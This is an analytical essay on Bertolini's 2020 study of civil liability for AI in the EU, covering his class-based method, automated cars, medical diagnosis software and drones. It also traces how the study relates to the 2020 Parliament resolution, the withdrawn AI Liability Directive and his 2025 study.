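Bertolini's method has three steps:

1. Identify a class of applications with similar technical features and similar legal problems.
2. Examine how existing European and national law works for that class, including the incentives it creates and the victims it fails.
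3. Propose a reform only if the law works badly. The reform should make one party strictly liable, with a right of recourse and, where appropriate, compulsory insurance or a cap.

He applies these steps to four classes.

| Application | Existing law | Problem found | Party chosen | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Workplace safety law, national accident insurance, contracts, PLD | None that requires reform | Employer, as now | No change needed |
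| Automated cars | National traffic law, compulsory motor insurance, PLD | Overlapping rules and many possible defendants | Producer or owner | High |
| Medical diagnosis | Medical negligence, contract law, PLD | Pressure on doctors to practise defensively, and gaps for patients | Hospital, producer or service provider | High |
| Drones | EU safety and insurance rules, national liability law, PLD | Differences between countries and some overlap | Operator; for non-commercial flights, the owner alone or with the operator | Lower |

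**Industrial robots** form one class, which includes collaborative robots that work beside people, mobile robots, and exoskeletons that workers wear. These machines are very different, but trained staff use them all in factories where one employer is responsible for safety. An injured worker can claim from a social security scheme or from the employer, whether or not the robot was defective. The employer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or installer, and has the expertise to do so. Bertolini concludes that no reform is necessary, though he gives no figures for how much of a worker's loss the national schemes cover.

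The grouping depends more on the workplace than on the technology, so the same device can belong to a different class when it is used at home. Bertolini notes that someone who buys an exoskeleton for personal use would lack the employer's protection and would face the usual problems with the PLD.

**Automated cars.** European law requires car owners to insure against harm to pedestrians and passengers, but national law decides who is liable. A 2017 German law requires drivers of highly automated cars to supervise the system and take back control when necessary. If the driver is not at fault, the owner is liable. A 2018 British law extended compulsory insurance to technical failures of the automated system and made the owner liable if the car was uninsured.

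Bertolini expects more such national laws if the EU does nothing. He recommends a separate EU law that makes either the producer or the owner strictly liable, because reforming the PLD would take too long and leave national differences in place. He does not choose between the two, which is a large omission in a proposal whose main advantage is naming one party. He thinks the choice might influence whether manufacturers build cars with no driver or cars in which automation is optional.

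**Drones.** Most member states already had at least one strict liability rule for drones, but they disagreed on who was liable. Spain and Poland held the operator liable, while Denmark and Sweden held the owner liable. Ireland and the Czech Republic required fault. EU law set minimum insurance by weight, and Bertolini would also consider the height of the area below and the operator's experience. He recommends uniform EU rules and a compensation fund for accidents with uninsured or unidentified drones, but considers action less urgent than for cars.

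Bertolini's reasoning about drones is hard to reconcile with his attack on the Expert Group. He praises EU drone safety rules for matching their requirements to the level of risk, and he rejects liability caps because drone accidents will probably not be catastrophic. His approach still differs in part from the Expert Group's, because he holds the same party responsible whatever the risk, but he relies on estimates of harm that he elsewhere says cannot be made reliably.

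### The 5% of wrong diagnoses

The medical case is the most difficult of the four. Bertolini treats surgical robots that a surgeon controls directly like other surgical tools. He separates them from software that analyses patient data and suggests a diagnosis, where the doctor makes the final decision. In his example, the producer states that the software is wrong 5% of the time, and a doctor follows one of the wrong suggestions and prescribes a harmful treatment.

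If the software malfunctioned, the patient might have a claim under the PLD, provided the software counted as a product. If the mistake was one of the expected 5%, the software probably had no defect, because users could not reasonably expect it to be right every time. The producer could also argue that the doctor caused the harm by accepting the suggestion. The patient could sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, but following a system with a proven record of accuracy may be good evidence of careful practice. She could therefore get no compensation, even if everyone agrees that the diagnosis was wrong.

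The 2024 directive removes the doubt about software, but it does not turn an ordinary, disclosed error rate into a defect.

The doctor's own incentives are also a problem. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom the software misdiagnoses 50. A doctor who uses her own judgement corrects 20 of these mistakes but wrongly overrules 10 correct diagnoses. That leaves 50 − 20 + 10 = 40 wrong diagnoses, so her patients are better off overall, but the 10 patients whose correct diagnoses she overruled can each point to the right answer on the screen. If she had always followed the software, 50 patients would have been misdiagnosed, but she would probably have faced less risk of a successful claim. Bertolini expects doctors to respond with defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that protect them from lawsuits more than they help patients. Doctors might also tell patients whether they are following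 the software and treat the patient's consent as acceptance of the risk.

Bertolini would therefore shield doctors from liability connected with these systems and make the hospital, the producer or the service provider strictly and absolutely liable. Of the three, the hospital best fits his later preference for the party that last dealt with the victim. If 5 of the 50 misdiagnosed patients suffered losses of €20,000 each, compensation would total €100,000, or €100 for each of the 1,000 diagnoses.

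This rule has a drawback that he does not examine. Suppose doctors working alone would have misdiagnosed 100 of the same patients. The hospital would normally pay only for those whose doctors were negligent, but with the software it would pay for every harmful error, so it could pay more for using the more accurate method. Strict liability for all misdiagnoses, with or without software, would avoid that bias, but it would be a general reform of medical liability, not a rule for one class of AI.

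### Robotaxis and general-purpose models

Bertolini assumed that most driverless cars would belong to private owners, with mobility services as the exception, and he did not expect full automation soon. Companies such as Waymo now run fleets of driverless taxis. A fleet company can monitor its vehicles, withdraw them from service and insure them together. This makes it more like a drone operator than a motorist, and it meets his tests for the responsible party better than a private owner does.

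The method can deal with this by making fleets a separate class. A law written for private cars might work less well. If it held the owner liable, that would often be the fleet company. If it held the producer liable, that could be the vehicle's manufacturer, even when the fleet company had supplied the driving software. The classes therefore need revision when business models change, even if the machines stay much the same.

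General-purpose models are a greater challenge to this approach. One model can now write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks for a user, so it has no single intended purpose by which to class it. Bertolini described general AI, a single system that can perform tasks across different fields, as decades away, and he thought chatbots posed no significant risk when people used them for their intended purpose.

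Bertolini's emphasis on use offers a partial answer. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model for diagnosis, the rules for medical diagnosis could apply, and if a bank uses it to trade shares, the rules for trading could. This works when a professional stands between the model and the victim, but less well when someone with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice at home. Bertolini cites an EU regulation under which general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in healthcare, so a class based on medical devices would not cover this case either. An AI agent that reads a prescription, orders the medicine and pays for it would cross several classes in one task.

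A single fault in a model could also harm people in many fields. Hospitals, banks and shops would compensate their victims under different laws and then try to recover the money from the same developer. According to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, the European Parliament's research service recommended in September 2024 that a proposed AI liability law cover general-purpose AI as well as prohibited and high-risk uses. By 2025 Bertolini himself was advocating a common regime for high-risk systems.

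### Slow laws and uncovered victims

Making laws for one class at a time is slow, and a new technology may injure people before it has a law of its own. Bertolini suggests that a dedicated agency or group of experts could monitor technologies and identify those that need prompt action. He also expects most applications to need no special law, which would keep the number of classes manageable.

Monitoring could help lawmakers notice problems sooner, but the Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on each law. Bertolini rejected reform of the PLD as the solution for cars partly because it would take too long. The replacement directive took about two years from proposal to adoption, with about two more before it applied to new products. Bertolini gives no reason to think that a separate law on cars would be faster, let alone several laws on different technologies.

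Victims outside a regulated class would still have national law and product liability law, but Bertolini's case for reform rests on how badly those rules serve people harmed by complex systems. A general rule could protect these victims until lawmakers had studied the technology and written a better one. Its boundaries would be vague, as he warns, leaving some companies unsure whether it applied to them, but he does not compare that uncertainty with the losses victims would suffer while waiting for a specific rule.

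## How far did the study shape the October 2020 resolution and later EU law?

The Legal Affairs Committee already had a draft report when Bertolini finished his study in July 2020. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, wrote it as the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes the first version of its position. The draft, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), is dated 4 May. The committee adopted an amended version on 1 October. The full Parliament followed on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's records.

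The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution, not a law. The Parliament cannot formally propose EU legislation, so it used the resolution to ask the European Commission to do so and attached the full text of the regulation it wanted.

### Bertolini's criticism of the draft

Voss wanted strict liability for the "deployer" of a high-risk AI system, whom he defined as the person who decides on the system's use, controls the risk and benefits from its operation. In a footnote, Bertolini gives "deployer" as an example of an umbrella term so broad that a victim may not know whom to sue. He then illustrates the problem with the pedestrian on the zebra crossing, who has six possible defendants.

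This criticism is only partly fair, because a deployer had to meet all three conditions, and the internet provider in Bertolini's example doesn't decide to use the automated car. Voss also left product liability law to cover the producer and the "backend operator", a company that continuously supports the system. The pedestrian might still have had to choose between the driver, the owner and a mobility service, but probably not among all six parties.

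Despite this dispute, Bertolini and Voss agreed on several points. Voss's draft called for an EU regulation and a review of the Product Liability Directive, and it based liability on control of the risk. Bertolini wrote that general proposals shared this last element with his risk-management approach. These points of agreement can't be evidence that his study influenced the resolution, because they were in the draft before he delivered the study.

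### What changed between May and October

| Issue | Voss, May | Bertolini, July | European Parliament, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of law | One EU regulation | Separate EU laws, usually regulations | One EU regulation |
| Product liability | Review the PLD | Reform the PLD and add special rules | Revise the PLD, perhaps as a regulation |
| Who pays the victim | Deployer | One party, chosen for each class of applications | Frontend and backend operators |
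| More than one liable party | Joint and several liability, normally in equal shares | One defendant with recourse against others | Joint and several liability, in shares based on control |
| Strict liability | Five listed types of system | Classes that existing law handles badly | High-risk systems, on a list still to be written |
| Other AI systems | Presumed fault | Existing law | Presumed fault |
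| Victim's own fault | No payment if the victim was solely or predominantly responsible | Some payment unless the victim was solely responsible | No payment only if the victim was solely to blame |
| Maximum payment | €10 million for death or injury, €2 million for property | Caps suited to each technology | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for property or some non-material harm |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk systems | Compulsory where suitable | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
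| Compensation funds | No public EU fund; temporary national funds in exceptional cases | Public or private funds where insurance fails | As in May, plus national funds for some systems not yet listed |
| Legal personality for AI | No | Possible for a few services | Unnecessary |

The October text is closer to Bertolini's position than the May draft was on some points, most clearly on the victim's own fault. Voss would have denied compensation to victims who were mainly responsible for an accident, but the Parliament limited this exception to victims solely to blame, as Bertolini had recommended. The Parliament's requests for reform of the PLD were also much more detailed, and included clarifying whether digital content and services count as products and considering a reversed burden of proof in clearly defined cases.

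The Parliament was also less confident than Voss that the market would develop whatever insurance was needed. It warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably lead to disproportionately high premiums, a concern Bertolini shared.

Other changes went against Bertolini's advice. The Parliament replaced the deployer with two kinds of operator, which gave victims more potential defendants. It also lowered the caps and still applied the same amounts to every high-risk system.

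Similar wording is weak evidence of the study's influence because many other people were trying to change the text. Parltrack lists 588 amendments on the file. Members of the transport committee were discussing language close to Bertolini's central principle on 18 May, two months before he finished the study. One amendment with that date describes an operator with more control than the owner or user as "best positioned to manage the risks" and therefore liable. Bertolini had been writing about robots and liability since at least 2013, so his ideas may have reached members earlier, but that influence would not have come from the study.

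The resolution opens with a list of documents that the Parliament took into account. The list includes the Expert Group's report, a 2016 study on civil law rules for robotics and an assessment by the Parliament's research service of the benefits of EU action, but not Bertolini's study. The research service's assessment was missing from Voss's list in May, so somebody updated the list during revision without adding Bertolini's study. Such lists are formal, however, and members may have read a study without citing it.

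In 2025 Bertolini wrote that the resolution took account of the experts' recommendations, citing his own study and the Expert Group's report. He has an obvious interest in that claim, and he did not identify a provision that came from his study. Some influence is plausible, because the committee had commissioned the study and could use it when revising the draft. But none of this evidence connects a particular change to Bertolini, and the Parliament rejected his two most distinctive recommendations, a single defendant and separate laws for each class.

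### The case for the Parliament's choices

The European Parliament focused on operators because it thought other rules already dealt with most claims against producers and hackers. Someone hit by a delivery robot usually has no contract with its operator and would struggle to prove that the operator was careless. Yet the operator may be the first party the victim can identify. The Parliament compared the operator to a car owner, who also controls a risk to the public.

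A frontend operator has some control over a risk connected with the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, and so also has some control. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly and severally liable and would divide the cost according to how much control each had.

Suppose a driverless shuttle injures someone, causing €100,000 in damage, and a court attributes 30% of the control to the shuttle company and 70% to the firm that supplies its navigation data. The victim could claim the full €100,000 from the shuttle company, which could then recover €70,000 from the navigation firm. If the shuttle company were bankrupt and uninsured, the victim could claim from the navigation firm instead. Under Bertolini's one-stop-shop, the victim would in that case need a compensation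 fund or another source of payment.

In 2025 Bertolini called the number of possible operators the resolution's main weakness. He argued that one automated car could have several, from its mechanic to its network provider. In his reading, each would be liable only if the risk it controlled had caused the accident, so the victim would still have to find out what went wrong.

The Parliament's text doesn't clearly support that reading. It makes the operator of a high-risk system liable for "any harm or damage" that the system's activity causes, and makes multiple operators jointly liable. On a more literal reading, the victim would have to show that the system caused her injury, but not which operator's part had failed. Bertolini's objection about duplicate insurance is stronger, because the extra premiums would raise prices even if victims had no difficulty claiming.

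Under the Parliament's proposal, backend operators would be strictly liable only if the Product Liability Directive (PLD) did not already cover them, but the Parliament also wanted a revised PLD to treat them as producers. If both reforms had passed, victims might have had to prove a defect to claim from many of these companies, and would often have lost the promised choice between two strictly liable operators.

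The Parliament agreed with part of Bertolini's argument for separate laws. It called sector-specific rules "preferable" but thought a common framework was necessary for clarity and equal standards across the EU. Voss had written nearly the same thing in May, so this agreement did not come from the study either.

A list of high-risk systems is easier to update than separate laws, because the Commission could change it without a new legislative procedure each time. The Parliament wanted the list reviewed at least every six months, with advice from national experts, companies, consumer groups and others. It reserved strict liability for systems that might injure people at random, such as passers-by in a public square. Surgical patients, by contrast, have usually agreed to the use of the system.

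Voss had listed drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places as high-risk. The Parliament left the list blank, so its large majority agreed on strict liability for high-risk systems but not on which systems those were. The Parliament also wanted strict liability for an unassessed system that repeatedly caused serious harm, and suggested that a later listing could apply retroactively. That would help the victims, but an operator might learn only after an accident that it should have had insurance.

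For systems not on the list, a court would presume that the operator was at fault. If a robotic lawnmower ruined a neighbour's flower bed, its owner could avoid liability by showing that she had chosen a suitable machine, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. The neighbour would be better off than under an ordinary fault-based rule, but could still receive nothing from a careful owner.

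The European Parliament wanted operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance up to its liability caps. It argued that these caps could be much lower than the Product Liability Directive's because they covered one operation of one system, whereas a product defect can affect a whole product line.

The caps were unclearly drafted, however. The €2 million limit refers to harm to "an affected person", but the next paragraph reduces everyone's payment if the combined compensation exceeds the maximum. Bertolini reads this as one limit for the whole accident. If a driverless bus hit ten people and each lost €500,000, Voss's limit would have covered their combined €5 million loss in full, but on Bertolini's reading of the October text each would receive only €200,000.

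The Parliament opposed a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. Voss had argued that such schemes would burden taxpayers unnecessarily, and that insurers would develop the cover operators needed. The Parliament allowed for temporary national funds after accidents with exceptionally high losses. It also considered legal personality for AI unnecessary because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. In 2017 it had asked the Commission to explore the idea of "electronic persons", but by October 2020 it was less open to the idea than Bertolini was.

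Other legal scholars disagreed with the resolution or with Bertolini's praise for it. He considered its strict liability rule simple to apply, but noted that Gerhard Wagner disagreed in a 2022 article. Li and colleagues preferred to make most users liable only for fault. That approach suits a private owner of an automated car, who may count as its frontend operator despite having no influence over its software.

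### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with two proposals. One became the 2024 directive, which met some of the Parliament's requests for reform of the PLD. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept national fault-based rules and made them easier to use. It did not adopt strict liability for operators or a single defendant.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could have presumed part of the causal link. Suppose a hospital ignored the instructions for its diagnostic software and a patient received a wrong diagnosis. The patient would still have had to prove that the hospital was at fault and that the diagnosis harmed her. The court could then have presumed that the hospital's fault led to the wrong diagnosis, unless the hospital proved otherwise. If the hospital had done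 nothing wrong, she would have had no claim under these rules. Under the Parliament's proposal, the hospital would have been strictly liable if the software was on the high-risk list. Otherwise, it would have had to prove that it had been careful.

Bertolini objected that claimants would gain little from a complicated procedure. The proposal relied on a standard idea of fault as the breach of specific duties, but in areas such as medical malpractice courts normally examine how the particular professional behaved. He expected judges in different countries to interpret the presumptions differently and often to prefer their own national rules. The limited use of the PLD gave him some reason to expect this, but the prediction was never tested because the law did not take effect.

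Even this modest proposal did not attract enough support. In September 2024 the Parliament's research service suggested replacing it with a directly applicable regulation on software liability that combined fault-based and strict liability. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also argued that the EU needed to simplify its digital rules before adding more. Voss wanted to keep working on the proposal, but in May the Parliament's consumer protection committee called it premature and unnecessary and urged Voss's committee to recommend rejecting it. The Commission withdrew it later that year.

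Bertolini describes these events as a reversal of EU policy. In the late 2010s, EU institutions planned binding liability rules and voluntary ethical guidelines. They instead adopted binding safety duties in the AI Act of 2024 and no special liability law for AI. The emphasis on safety rules fits his doubts about deterrence, but it leaves injured people without the reliable compensation he wanted.

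### What Bertolini changed in 2025

The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a second study from Bertolini while the proposal's future was uncertain. The Parliament's page for this study, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, is dated 24 July 2025 and describes its main recommendation as strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. Bertolini kept the one-stop-shop, recourse and the priority on compensation from the 2020 study, but no longer called for a separate liability law for each class of applications.

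Bertolini still thought separate classes were better in principle. He expected lawmakers to eventually stop regulating "AI" and return to regulating medicine, traffic and financial markets, taking AI into account in each. But he acknowledged that separate laws would take more time and money. The AI Act had also made the high-risk category part of European law, and using it for liability too would keep the two sets of rules consistent.

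Bertolini still did not believe that the high-risk category measured risk accurately. He pointed out that two similar industrial robots in the same kind of workplace could be classified differently because their certification requirements differed. If only one counted as high-risk, a worker injured by it could have a strict liability claim that a colleague injured by the other robot would not have. A company can also document why it believes its system is not high-risk without an authority confirming the conclusion, so a court might have to decide the question after an accident.

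Bertolini therefore wanted an official procedure to certify whether a system was high-risk. He also thought that the Parliament's plan for a regularly updated list might have given companies more certainty than the AI Act does. He had already written in 2020 that a precise, closed list could provide certainty, but he objected then that a list based on risk would group together technologies that needed different liable parties.

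Bertolini proposed no special rule for AI systems outside the high-risk category. The legal definition of AI is so broad that he feared such a rule would gradually displace much of national liability law. He still preferred the Parliament's presumption of fault for these systems to the Commission's proposal.

The wider scope of the new rule also explains why he now rejected caps. He thought the Parliament's €2 million cap might be excessive for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car crash with several victims. He also thought victims should be able to claim for damage to the AI system itself, so that the buyer of a wrecked car would not need a second lawsuit under different rules.

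The clearest documented influence is that of the resolution on Bertolini's later work. His 2025 study takes its concept of the "operator" from the resolution and narrows it to one professional party for each system. His alternative is to use the AI Act's "provider" and "deployer". He had criticised the word "deployer" in Voss's draft, but the AI Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. For a privately owned automated car, that would normally leave the company that marketed the automated system as the defendant, which would largely settle the choice between producer and owner that he had left open in 2020.

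Bertolini compared four options for the Commission's proposal. His first choice was to turn it into a strict liability law for high-risk systems, preferably as a regulation. He would have accepted a special fault-based rule for those systems as a compromise. He rejected withdrawal because national laws would continue to diverge, but thought adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse, since a weak directive could delay a better law for years.
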